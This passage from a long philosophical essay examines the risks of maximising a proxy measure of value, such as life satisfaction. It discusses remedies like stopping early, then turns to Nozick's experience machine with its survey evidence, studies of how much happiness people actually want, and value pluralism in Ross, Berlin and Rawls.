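Cross and colleagues also proved a version for worlds that can vary continuously. Roughly, they construct the proxy by taking people's true values and adding a very narrow spike at the worst outcome, which gives that outcome the highest value. The spike can be narrow enough for the proxy to pass any test that limits how often it is badly wrong, unless the limit is zero. Yet a maximiser with unlimited power will bring about the worst outcome.

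These theorems prove that ruinous proxies exist, but not that they are common. Cross and colleagues say that the proxy with the spike is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to match human values well. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how people or machines acquire their proxies, which the model doesn't include.

They also proved that a proxy can go badly wrong even if it counts everything that matters. A restaurant manager who cares about both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction may weigh the two so badly that satisfaction disappears. Again, the proof shows only that this could happen.

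In the case of happiness and beauty, moderate mistakes in weighting do little damage. A planner who counted both, but gave happiness three times its proper weight, would end with 3.91 units of happiness and 2.32 of beauty, for a total of 6.23, about 0.4 below the best possible. Beauty would disappear only if the planner gave happiness at least nineteen times its proper weight.

Leaving beauty out altogether loses 2.4 units, six times as much as counting it at a third of its proper weight. This supports a reader of Karnofsky's essay who suggested that effective altruists avoid the dangers of maximising by hedging, because they are unsure what the good is. People who doubt that beauty matters but still give it some weight will keep a good deal of it, though hedging can't protect anything that nobody has thought of.

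### Changing the measure or stopping early

Neth presents the problem as a dilemma for anyone who makes decisions by maximising something. A measure that captured everything of value would be too complicated to use, and a measure simple enough to use will leave something out. He thinks this applies to effective altruism and to governments' cost-benefit analysis. Consistent preferences don't solve the problem, because a person can consistently pursue the wrong goal.

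One remedy is to forbid the maximiser to change anything that the proxy ignores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under this rule, gains in a suitably chosen proxy are real gains. In the example that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, the planner would leave beauty alone and raise happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. Laws that protect historic buildings or free speech do something similar for particular goods. But a general rule is hard to enforce when we don't know everything that needs protection.

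Another remedy is to change the proxy as circumstances change. When the world has 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, the resources needed to produce a little more happiness could instead produce about four times as much beauty. The planner should then switch to beauty, and stop when a little more of either would take the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a strategy of this kind can reach the best world the available resources allow. At each stage, it shifts resources from the feature where they do the least good to the one where they do the most, and keeps the other features fixed.

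Neth replies that this requires us to measure every feature and know how much each contributes to true value at every stage. People use proxies because they can't do that.

A less ambitious approach is to replace a proxy when we notice a fault in it, or to use several proxies at once. How well this works depends on the fault. *Building less-flawed metrics* traces the failures of metrics to four causes: a lack of suitable data, imperfect correlation with the goal, incentives to exploit the correlation, and confusion about the goal. A government that distrusts its happiness survey can improve the questions or survey more people, but neither will help if its ministers disagree about whether happiness is the goal.

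Neth's last remedy, which he calls "chill optimization", requires much less knowledge. We choose the best proxy we can find, push it higher and stop when things start to get worse. Then we look for a better proxy and begin again. We need to know only whether the world is getting better or worse, not by how much. In the example that starts with 3 units of each, the planner would stop soon after beginning to cut beauty, with a total near 6.58. This method prevents a long decline, but Neth doesn't claim that it will lead to the best possible world, or even to any improvement, since things might get worse from the first step.

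Cross and colleagues recommend limiting the pressure in a different way, by having a system pick at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth of options instead of taking the one with the highest score. If only a tiny fraction of the options have disastrously mistaken scores, a random choice will rarely land on one of them. However, this doesn't help when most of the top tenth share the same fault, as they would if every high-scoring option sacrificed beauty.

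Stopping early seems the most practical of these remedies for public policy. Neth also finds it plausible there, but he recognises several difficulties. The harm may appear only after a delay, or a natural disaster may make things worse while the policy is doing good. An institution may also have legal reasons to carry on after its proxy has failed. And stopping can't undo permanent losses, such as a town's destruction of an archive that it later misses.

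Evidence that things are getting worse also has to come from outside the proxy. A hospital's waiting times may look excellent while its care gets worse, and its managers will find out only if they listen to nurses and patients. A government that maximises life satisfaction has the same problem, because its surveys won't detect the loss of something people don't miss. It would have to listen to the few people who still cared about the archive, even though satisfying them would hardly change the average.

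## Does the experience machine show that happiness is not all that matters?

The example of happiness and beauty assumed that beauty is worth something apart from the happiness it brings. Hedonists deny this, and the best-known argument against them is a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974). *The Experience Machine*, a passage in his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. Users float in a tank while the machine stimulates their brains, so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose their experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and while in the tank they believe that everything is really happening. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after other people. Nozick asked whether we would plug in for life, and expected us to refuse.

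Nozick gave three reasons not to plug into the machine. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. And the machine confines us to a world that people have made, without contact with any deeper reality. Nozick then imagined further machines to supply what was missing. One would turn us into any sort of person we wanted to be, and another would produce any results we would have produced in the world. He found these disturbing too, because they would live our lives for us.

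The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had discussed a simpler case a year earlier, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He imagined a man with electrodes in his brain who gives himself pleasure by pressing switches. Smart thought we would call this man contented but hesitate to call him happy, because calling someone happy partly expresses approval of how they live. But we might dislike the electrodes only because pressing switches all day sounds dull. Nozick's machine avoids that problem by giving its user the experience of a full and varied life.

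Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989). This time the choice was for the rest of one's life, without a break every two years. He asked whether life on the machine would be the best life there is, or tie for best, as it should if only our feelings matter. He made clear that he wasn't asking whether it would be better than a life of torture.

Nozick also gave an example that doesn't involve a machine. We would not want a child of ours to have a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they never discovered. In his example, the child grows up to make art that critics praise but laugh at in private, their partner is secretly unfaithful, and their own children detest them. Such a person enjoys feeling loved because they think they are loved, and they want the love as well as the enjoyment.

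### From refusing the machine to being worse off in it

Nozick did not set out his argument formally, but we can write it like this.

1. If hedonism is true, the life with the best balance of pleasure over pain is the best life for the person who lives it.
2. The machine could give most people a better balance than they would have outside.
3. Most people would refuse to plug in.
4. They would refuse because they value contact with reality for its own sake, and not because of some bias or misunderstanding.
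5. If most people value something for its own sake, it is good for them.
6. So contact with reality is good for people apart from any pleasure it brings, life in the machine need not be best for them, and hedonism is false.

The weak step is premise 5, which infers what is good for people from what they would choose. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) argues that Nozick confuses two senses of "matters". Rain on a wedding day matters to the couple in the sense that they care about it, but that doesn't make dry weather one of the things that make a life go well.

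Silverstein extends Parfit's example of an addictive drug to desires that nearly everyone shares. He imagines a world where people are hooked on cigarettes they neither enjoy nor want to give up. Smoking would still do them no good, so even a nearly universal desire can be a poor guide to welfare.

In 1989 Nozick wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He therefore did not think that getting whatever we want is what makes life good. On his view, our refusal to plug in is evidence about what is good for us. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument is most convincing in this form: so many people value reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it really is valuable. But the argument is weaker if there are other good explanations for why people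 refuse.

### Why people refuse

Most people do refuse the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. Experiments since Nozick have mostly tested premise 4.

One rival explanation is status quo bias, an unjustified preference for leaving things as they are. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (Felipe De Brigard, 2010) tested this by reversing the choice. De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that someone had connected them to a machine by mistake and that their whole life so far had been a simulation. They could go back to their real life, or stay and have the memory of learning this erased. Of the 24 students told nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. The figure was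 87% among the 24 told that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50% among the 24 told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

De Brigard concluded that people mostly prefer the life they already have, so their refusal to enter Nozick's machine is not evidence that they value reality. He defended the same view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also mentioned aversion to risk.

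His results don't quite support this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13% of students who chose to leave the machine. But those students would have been leaving it for prison, and Nozick had ruled out comparisons with terrible lives. If status quo bias fully explained why people refuse Nozick's machine, far more than 46% of the first group should have stayed. Each percentage also comes from only 24 people.

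De Brigard's machine also offered no extra pleasure, only the life the students already knew, with their friends in it. They could therefore have chosen to stay out of loyalty to those friends. When he told another group that life outside was "not at all like" the one they had experienced, 59% chose to stay. Basil Smith later surveyed a more varied sample from two countries, stressing that people who left would have to start life afresh, and 71% said they would stay.

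Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He described a stranger named Boris who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now live in one or the other permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers told students to ignore the effects on other people, assume the machine works perfectly, and say what was best for Boris. Of roughly 80 students, 55% recommended the machine.

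In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) broke the rise from 16% to 55% into stages. Different students answered each version. The two middle figures below are calculated from the differences he gave.

| Version | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
| Reworded to reduce irrelevant worries | about 32% |
| The same choice, made for a stranger | about 44% |
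| A stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine | 55% |

Giving the stranger a history in both worlds, the most direct correction for status quo bias, added only about 12 percentage points. Choosing for someone else added about as much, but this may be because we are less biased about strangers' lives, or because we think more about a stranger's comfort and less about what would make their life meaningful.

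In the last version, 45% still recommended reality, although the machine was vastly more enjoyable. The other 55% need not be hedonists. Rowland points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) that someone can think reality is good for Boris but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Weijers himself concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only our mental states matter.

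People may also refuse the machine because they distrust it. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's version in Weijers's experiment ignored some part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Hindriks and Douven (2018) therefore replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences. They found that 29% of people would use the machine, 53% would take the pill, and 89% would take a different pill that improved their general functioning.

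The rise from 29% to 53% seems to support hedonism less than it first appears to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so those who take it keep their real friends and work. Nearly half still did not choose it, even though all they would give up is having feelings that fit their circumstances.

People may also refuse because they don't want to abandon others. Nozick told readers to ignore this, but some of Weijers's students still said they had responsibilities. In 2018 Weijers asked 140 Americans, recruited online, about a machine for one person that would provide enhanced versions of everyone they cared about. He told them to ignore the effects on others, and 42% said they should accept. He then told 101 other people that all their family and friends had already entered machines, and that they would never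 be in contact again either way, and 68% said they should accept.

People seem to find reality much less appealing when their friends have left it for the machine. Some may have taken their friends' decisions as a sign that the machine was good, but the result also suggests that many of us value contact with particular people rather than with reality in general. That is still a problem for hedonists, because the machine would supply the *feeling* of being with those people in both versions.

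People might refuse the machine out of concern for others, so Kelly Inglis (2021) asked participants about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives pure pleasure and no simulated world. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought this would be a good future. They may have been judging what is right for the world, or have found such a life boring or disgusting, so her result is weak evidence about what is good for one person.

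Professional philosophers are no more willing to plug in than most other people. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 77% of the 1,642 who answered leaned towards not entering the machine, 13% towards entering, and 10% gave another answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. However, the survey's *Editors' thoughts* suggests that perhaps the question should have been whether entering is rational. A philosopher could refuse for the sake of a partner while believing that the machine offered the better life.

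Philosophical training doesn't seem to remove the distortions either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, in which philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the machine. Some of the philosophers who chose reality misread or resisted the scenario, including one who explained that his girlfriend would be sad. They made up 46% of that group, compared with 39% among laypeople.

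### Two lives that feel the same

In *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016), Eden Lin proposed comparing two lives instead of asking whether anyone would or should plug in. Two people have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives, but one lives in the real world and the other in a machine. Their lives contain the same pleasures and pains, so hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them. Hedonism is therefore false if the real life is even slightly better.

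Lin's argument doesn't need premises 3 to 5. We judge directly how well each life goes, so status quo bias doesn't affect the judgment, and it doesn't matter what most people would choose. Shelly Kagan had used the same structure in 1994 to compare a businessman whose family loves him with one whose family only pretends to.

Rowland tested something similar on 81 people recruited online. He rewrote the story of Boris so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 people (90%) said Boris should choose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave participants no way to say the lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

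A more serious objection is that Boris would lose nothing by choosing reality. Someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should still choose the real life, in case hedonism is false. Rowland's result therefore doesn't show how many people reject hedonism, or how much pleasure they would give up for reality. Lin's question is less open to this objection, because the same person, if asked which life *is* better, could answer that the two lives are almost certainly equally good.

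Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that we prefer the real life on moral grounds, because a person living it helps others and a person in the machine does not. That may explain our reaction to a scientist who only seems to make discoveries, but it explains the case of the deceived businessman less well. Even if he and a businessman whose family really loves him employed the same number of people and gave the same amount to charity, most of us would still rather be the one who is loved.

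In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino had ordinary people choose on behalf of others whose beliefs differed from the truth. He found that 42% treated welfare as independent of what the person believed, 22% as depending only on those beliefs, and 29% as depending on both belief and reality, so about seven in ten gave reality some weight. But Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that whether people call someone "happy", "doing well" or living a "good life" depends far more on the person's state of mind than on their outward circumstances. The two findings are compatible if most people think that reality matters to welfare but feelings matter more.

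### Replies from hedonists

In 2006, the hedonist Roger Crisp used a pair of lives like Lin's. In the real life, someone writes a great novel, makes important discoveries and shows courage and love. In the other, a machine supplies the same experiences. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) lists Crisp among the philosophers who suspect that evolution, or past associations with pleasure, may explain why we think the real life is better. People who cared whether their food and allies were real would have survived more often than people who were content with illusions. We would then value reality whether or not it is good in itself.

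An evolutionary explanation weakens our confidence in the intuition, but evolution also explains why we like pleasure and hate pain. A hedonist who dismisses the value of real friendship on these grounds needs another reason to trust the judgement that pleasure is good. Hedonists usually answer that we know pleasure is good by feeling it. That may be right, but it shows only that pleasure is *one* good thing.

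Silverstein also explains how we came to have the intuition. He draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who hold that we come to want things for their own sake after they have repeatedly made us happy. Deception usually ends in misery, so we learn to want the truth. Silverstein adds Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to get it, which would teach us to want other things more. These learned desires serve us well in ordinary life but mislead us about a machine that would make us happy. He further argues that hedonism best explains why all our desires lead back to happiness.

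This is a plausible account of why we might misjudge the machine, but a weak argument for hedonism. A child may learn to love mathematics because a teacher gave her sweets, but the sweets are not what makes mathematics worthwhile. If pleasure is simply how brains learn what to pursue, we could trace our desires back to it even if many other things were also good for us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the claim that a hidden wish for pleasure drives our refusal to enter the machine the most speculative of the proposed biases.

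Silverstein argues more convincingly that we may be judging whether life in the machine is admirable rather than how good it is for the person living it. Such a life might be unattractive or unworthy of a human being and still go very well for that person. Nozick could remove moral obligations from the story by letting everyone plug in, but no change to the story removes our views about which lives are admirable. The philosopher James Griffin had already denied, in *Well-Being* (1986), that his own preference for reality came from such views. He wanted contact with reality because it would make life better for *him*. Silverstein objects that Griffin gives no argument for this, but it is hard to see how either side could prove the other wrong.

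If Silverstein is right, the experience machine does not refute hedonism as a theory of welfare. But this defence relies on the claim that things other than welfare also give a life value, and someone who maximised happiness would sacrifice those things. It therefore does little to defend the World Happiness Report's treatment of wellbeing as the ultimate good.

Ben Bramble defends hedonism in the opposite way, by agreeing that plugging in might be bad for us. He suggests that the machine could not provide all the pleasures of love. In real life, someone who doesn't love us makes small mistakes, such as using the wrong tone of voice or missing a chance to comfort us. Our experience is poorer for it even if we never work out why. Bramble says the same of the deceived businessman, whose family could not keep up a perfect pretence for years. His view would explain why many of us would be more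 willing to enter a machine with our friends than to enter Nozick's alone.

Bramble is probably right that most real deceptions leave some trace in experience. But Nozick stipulated that the machine can provide the felt pleasures of being loved, and Lin stipulated that both lives feel exactly the same. Bramble accepts that if a machine could supply the pleasures of love, plugging in would be best. But he thinks our intuitions about such a machine are almost worthless, since we have no clear idea how it would work.

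Bramble offers a different machine that he finds easier to judge. It calculates every experience we would have had in reality and gives us exactly those. He thinks plugging in would make no difference to our welfare, though he recognises that not everyone will agree. People who think the loved businessman has the better life will probably disagree.

Bramble also argues that nothing can benefit or harm us without affecting our experience. If success or fame could benefit us without our noticing, they could do so after our deaths. But Van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame did not make his life any less unfortunate. Pluralists can agree about Van Gogh and still hold that part of the value of knowledge and friendship lies in things we never notice. Knowledge and friendship require someone alive to know things and have friends, so they can be good for us only while we are alive. Bramble's argument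 has more force against someone who thinks that fame, or the satisfaction of any desire, is good for us.

None of these replies shows that the two lives are equally good, but together they show that a hedonist can reasonably think so. The pluralist view of the deceived businessman is more natural, but hedonists can explain why it might be mistaken.

### Which measures are at risk

The experience machine is a problem for any measure of welfare that depends only on a person's state of mind. Someone in the machine would report that yesterday was wonderful and rate their life ten out of ten, so the problem applies to measures of both daily mood and life satisfaction. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, notes that many philosophers think the machine refutes all theories of welfare that consider only mental states, though she thinks its implications are more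 complex than they realise.

Life satisfaction is therefore no safer a measure than pleasure. Suppose two women each rate their lives at 9 for twenty years, but one's husband loves her and the other's secretly despises her. Each has 180 WELLBYs. If the deceived woman wants to be loved, not just to believe she is, her ratings never reflected that this desire went unmet.

One remedy is to count satisfaction only when it rests on true beliefs. The philosopher Fred Feldman has proposed a similar version of hedonism, in which the value of a pleasure depends partly on whether the person is enjoying something true. But survey interviewers can't apply such a correction, because they would have to check the beliefs behind each respondent's satisfaction, such as a wife's belief that her husband is sincere.

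The experience machine is a weaker objection to the theory that welfare consists in getting what we want, because people who want real love don't get it from a machine. But that theory implies that the minority who want to plug in would be better off inside, which most people find hard to accept. Measures of people's actual circumstances can detect some deceptions that satisfaction surveys miss, since a researcher can, for example, ask someone's friends whether the friendship is real.

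In his 1989 chapter, Nozick also objects to adding up happiness, and this objection doesn't depend on deception. Someone whose life satisfaction rises steadily from 4 to 8 over forty years has the same total, 240 WELLBYs, as someone whose satisfaction falls from 8 to 4 just as steadily. Nozick thought most of us would prefer the rising life, for ourselves and for our children, and would give up some total happiness to have it.

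The experience machine makes little practical difference to a donor choosing between therapy and cash, because neither programme works by deceiving people. It matters more when someone can raise the score by changing beliefs instead of facts. Suppose a government could make people slightly more satisfied by cleaning a river that nobody swims in, or get the same result more cheaply by falsely announcing that it had. A government maximising life satisfaction would have to make the announcement and leave the river dirty if nobody was likely to find out.

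## Do people want as much happiness as possible?

Many people who refuse Nozick's machine distrust it or would miss their friends. Ryan Briggs would decline perfect happiness even if no machine were involved. He nearly always rates his happiness 7 or 8 out of 10, and he doesn't try to raise it. If he scored 10 for a long time, he would worry about his mental state. He had children even though he expected them to make him less happy, and he doesn't regret it. Sometimes, when he feels good, he looks for art sad enough to make him cry.

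Briggs also pointed to the billions of very religious people, many of whom live in poor countries. The ones he knows don't seem to be trying to make their lives as happy or satisfying as possible. They care about their religious community, the glory of God and the afterlife. Briggs argued that effective altruists should give such people more options instead of imposing the goal of high subjective wellbeing on them.

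Briggs was describing himself and his acquaintances, but psychologists and economists have put similar questions to thousands of people.

### How much happiness people choose

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked people how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem they would choose for themselves if they could have any amount. They surveyed 2,392 adults in nine countries and territories, then another 5,650 in 27. On the happiness scale, 0 meant only sadness, and 100 meant only happiness and no sadness ever.

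In the first survey, fewer than one person in ten chose 100 for happiness, although more than a third chose perfect health. National averages across the five goods mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the second survey they ranged from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. The median desired lifespan in the first survey was 90 years if people aged normally and 120 if a pill kept them young, and only 29% wanted to live forever.

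Hornsey and colleagues had predicted that people would choose less in countries shaped by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism, which teach that good and bad experiences depend on each other. These are the results from the second survey.

| | Countries shaped by these traditions | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Average ideal for the five goods, from 0 to 100 | 72 | 78 |
| Average ideal IQ | 125 | 128 |
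| Median ideal lifespan, ageing normally | 85 | 90 |
| Median ideal lifespan, staying young | 100 | 150 |

The prediction held, but both groups chose levels well below the maximum. Their answers about happiness are hard to interpret, because anyone who would want to grieve for a parent has to choose less than 100. People also chose less than complete freedom, so the survey doesn't support maximising options over maximising happiness.

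Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, looked at life satisfaction instead of freedom from sadness. They combined two datasets, of 7,167 and 12,819 people, which together covered 61 countries. Participants read statements about being satisfied with one's life and said how far "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with them. In the larger dataset, which used a scale from 1 to 9, 97% thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter of participants were below the top of the scale and did not want to be happier.

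Ideal levels of happiness were highest in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. A country's ideal correlated at 0.56 with its score on an index of these five features, where 1 would be a perfect match, and at 0.51 after Krys and colleagues allowed for how satisfied people there already were. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness*, over 80% of participants in Germany and Iceland set their ideal above "very happy", while 70% in Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan set it below that.

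The two studies differ on who wants the most. In the second survey by Hornsey and colleagues, Mexico came first of 27 countries, Indonesia and the Philippines were close behind, and Germany was fifth from the bottom. Yet Krys and colleagues found that Latin Americans set lower ideals than north-western Europeans. This may be because Hornsey's team asked what people would choose for themselves and averaged five goods, while Krys's team asked how satisfied a perfect person would be. In Japan, where people prize constant self-improvement, respondents might think a perfect person would never be fully satisfied but still want a more satisfying life for themselves. We should therefore be cautious about calling the wish for maximum happiness Western. We can be more confident that only a minority choose the maximum, since both teams found this despite asking different questions.

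### Choosing against happiness

None of these surveys asked people to give anything up. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) presented 2,699 Americans with pairs of options, such as a job paying $80,000 that allows seven and a half hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that allows six. It asked most participants both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The participants were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a national sample reached by telephone, and students at Cornell University.

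The two answers matched 83% of the time. When they didn't, people mostly gave up happiness for the same option, as these results from the students show. The percentages exclude students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice | More common mismatch | Share | Opposite mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | Happier with sleep, chose pay | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | Happier with the passion, chose the practical career | 35% | 3% |
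| A selective college or a more sociable one | Happier at the sociable college, chose the selective one | 22% | 3% |
| An apple or an orange | Happier with the apple, chose the orange | 3% | 2% |

The economists included the choice of fruit as a check on their method, because they could think of no reason to choose a fruit except to enjoy it. They found almost no mismatches for fruit, but many in the decisions that students regarded as important.

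Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life. The students' own happiness accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, compared with 21% for the other eleven combined. Adding those eleven to happiness raised the figure only to 41%. After happiness, the strongest predictors were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status.

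So people usually choose the option they think will make them happier, but how often they do depends on what they would have to give up. Some of the Denver patients chose between a career that would bring fame after death and an easier one, at three different levels of pay. About 12% chose against their predicted happiness at any one level, but 22% of those whose answers were consistent did so at one or more levels. People who never sacrifice happiness in a survey may not have been offered enough in return.

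The team tried two historical questions on a smaller group of students. Most would rather be born in 1990 than in 1950 and expected to be happier that way. Among those whose choice conflicted with their expected happiness, more chose 1990 while expecting to be happier in 1950 than the reverse. The results were similar when the students chose between worlds with and without the freedoms that women have gained since the 1970s. Briggs similarly predicted that American women would overwhelmingly refuse to go back to the 1970s, even though they reported being happier then than they do now.

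All these choices were hypothetical. But in *Can marginal rates of substitution be inferred from happiness data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospital training posts. The students' rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between features of the posts, such as prestige, than their expected wellbeing did. The students were well informed and were making one of the biggest decisions of their careers, so we can't easily dismiss the difference as carelessness about an imaginary job.

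In the 2012 study, people gave more weight to money when choosing than when predicting their happiness. If life satisfaction understates how much people want money, then pricing a harm by comparing its effect on satisfaction with the effect of extra income will give a higher figure than people would pay to avoid the harm. This may partly explain why the two methods in HM Treasury's flooding case disagreed, even if people also underestimate how bad a flood would be.

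### The costs of aiming high

Some people don't seek as much happiness as possible because they think great happiness is dangerous. Krys and colleagues describe research on people who believe that happiness invites misfortune, makes someone a worse person, or harms others. In Japan, being happy can make people afraid of troubling others. Yukiko Uchida, a psychologist at Kyoto University, told the Association for Psychological Science that people there avoid maximising happiness partly because seeking ever more of it could hurt others.

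Some evidence of harm comes from comparing countries. Krys and colleagues found that alcohol use and bipolar disorder were more common in countries with higher ideals of happiness, with correlations above 0.4, while the correlation for drug use was about 0.3. They also cite Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener's finding that people in the happiest countries report less meaning in their lives than people in moderately happy ones.

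This evidence is weak. The links with alcohol and drugs faded once the researchers allowed for how WEIRD each country was. The link with bipolar disorder weakened but remained, and rich countries may also have more doctors to diagnose it. The researchers also warn that a pattern across countries doesn't show whether the people who want the most happiness are the ones who drink.

An older worry is that people who aim at happiness will miss it. John Stuart Mill wrote, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." He thought people find happiness along the way while pursuing something else. Henry Sidgwick called this the paradox of hedonism, but didn't think it made the pursuit of pleasure futile. He thought a sensible hedonist would sometimes stop thinking about pleasure and become absorbed in other things, since that brings more pleasure in the end.

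The paradox concerns how to become happy and doesn't settle whether happiness is the right goal. A gardener who forgets about happiness and ends up happier has not given up any happiness for the garden. The paradox also matters less to a charity than to an individual, because a charity can provide therapy for depression without asking patients to check all day whether they are happy. It would matter more to a government that urged its citizens to monitor and raise their own happiness scores.

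### Pleasure, satisfaction and mistakes

The Happier Lives Institute staff member who replied to Briggs thought he had confused feelings with life satisfaction. Most people don't want to feel happy at a funeral, but they can still want a life that satisfies them. When Briggs had children, he was probably giving up pleasant feelings for greater satisfaction. The same could be true of the art that makes him cry.

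This is a good answer to both examples, and to much of the survey by Hornsey and colleagues, where the top score ruled out ever being sad. But Krys and colleagues asked about satisfaction itself, and few people chose the maximum. In the Denver waiting room, Benjamin and colleagues found that people chose against their predicted happiness in 17% of cases and against their predicted life satisfaction in 11%. The medical students' choices were also closer to their expected satisfaction than to their expected feelings. Life satisfaction therefore captures more of what people want than happiness does, but not all of it.

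It may capture some religious aims too. A devout woman might rate her life by how faithfully she serves God, so her rating would reflect what she cares about most. But she might also accept a harder, less satisfying life to serve God better, and then a programme that raised her rating could work against that aim.

Defenders of happiness can also point out that people predict their feelings badly. This cannot explain the students' choices, because the economists compared those choices with the students' own predictions of what would make them happier. A student who wrongly expects more sleep to make her happier, but takes the higher salary anyway, is still choosing something else over happiness as she understands it.

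She might lack self-control, or not have thought it through. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about mismatches in their answers, only 7% called them mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. The other parts of life still helped to explain choices when the economists left these students out, and when they looked at what people *wanted* themselves to choose. The average gap between choice and predicted wellbeing was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when different people did, so asking the same person both questions seems to exaggerate the contrast.

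Modest ideals may reflect good judgement. Matthew Hornsey wrote in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that participants may have "accurate intuitions" about how to live a fulfilling life. Someone who expects constant cheerfulness to make life shallow can decline it and still want the best life overall. A defender of life satisfaction could agree with this but would still have to explain why the medical students departed from their own expectations of wellbeing.

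A hedonist can also reply that people can want things that do them no good. On this view, a student who takes the better-paid job has a worse life, however carefully she chose. Neither the surveys nor people's refusal to enter the machine can refute this. But someone who gives this reply can no longer defend life satisfaction as a measure that lets people set their own standards, because they are overruling people who considered a more satisfying life and chose something else.

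The disagreement matters most near the top of the scale. Almost everyone wants to be at least a little happy, so a charity that raises a depressed woman's life satisfaction from 3 to 5 is very probably giving her something she wants. If the gain lasts ten years, it counts as 20 WELLBYs. Raising Briggs from 8 to 10 for ten years would also count as 20, though he has said that he isn't trying to reach 10 and would be worried if he did.

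## If several things matter, must they be combined into one number?

Some American students chose higher pay even though they expected more sleep to make them happier, so they seem to have cared about more than happiness. Value pluralists think people are right to do so. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed four things that are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and people getting the pleasure or pain they deserve. Isaiah Berlin argued in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that the things people rightly value conflict, so even a well-run society has to give up some of one to get more of another. For example, unlimited liberty lets the strong exploit the weak, and a state can prevent that only by limiting liberty.

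If Ross and Berlin are right, it is a mistake to maximise happiness alone. But we might still combine all the goods into one number and maximise that.

### A life with one aim

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls objected to what he called a dominant end, an aim that takes absolute priority over all others. He could see why people want one. Someone planning a holiday may long to see both a great church in Rome and a great museum in Paris, and have no principle for choosing between them. With a dominant end, every such choice becomes a question of which option best serves that end, and only a lack of knowledge or difficult calculations can stop us from answering it.

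Rawls thought that organising a whole life around one dominant end sacrifices too much. Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, made serving God his dominant end, and concluded that we should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only when it serves God better. Thomas Aquinas allowed people to play and joke, as long as it didn't interfere with their final end. Rawls conceded that such a life breaks no rule of rational choice, but it struck him as mad. He wrote that it disfigures the self by putting it "in the service of one of its ends for the sake of system".

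Rawls argued that if pleasure is a feeling definite enough to measure, caring only about pleasure is as unbalanced as caring only about power, even though pleasure looks more humane because a hedonist can enjoy all sorts of things, including friends and hobbies. He also doubted that pleasure provides a single scale. Aristotle's good man prefers one noble year to many humdrum ones, and Petrarch thought a thousand pleasures were not worth one pain. We have to decide how much duration makes up for a loss of intensity, and how much pleasure makes up for pain, and we can't settle either question by measuring the feelings.

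This argument is weaker against life satisfaction. Rawls himself thought people are happy when a sensible plan of life is going well and they have good reason to expect that to continue. He called this kind of happiness an inclusive end because the plan can contain many aims. Someone who rates their life by how well their plans are going is reporting something similar. But they must already have decided how much work, family and religion matter to them, so aiming at a high rating can't help them decide.

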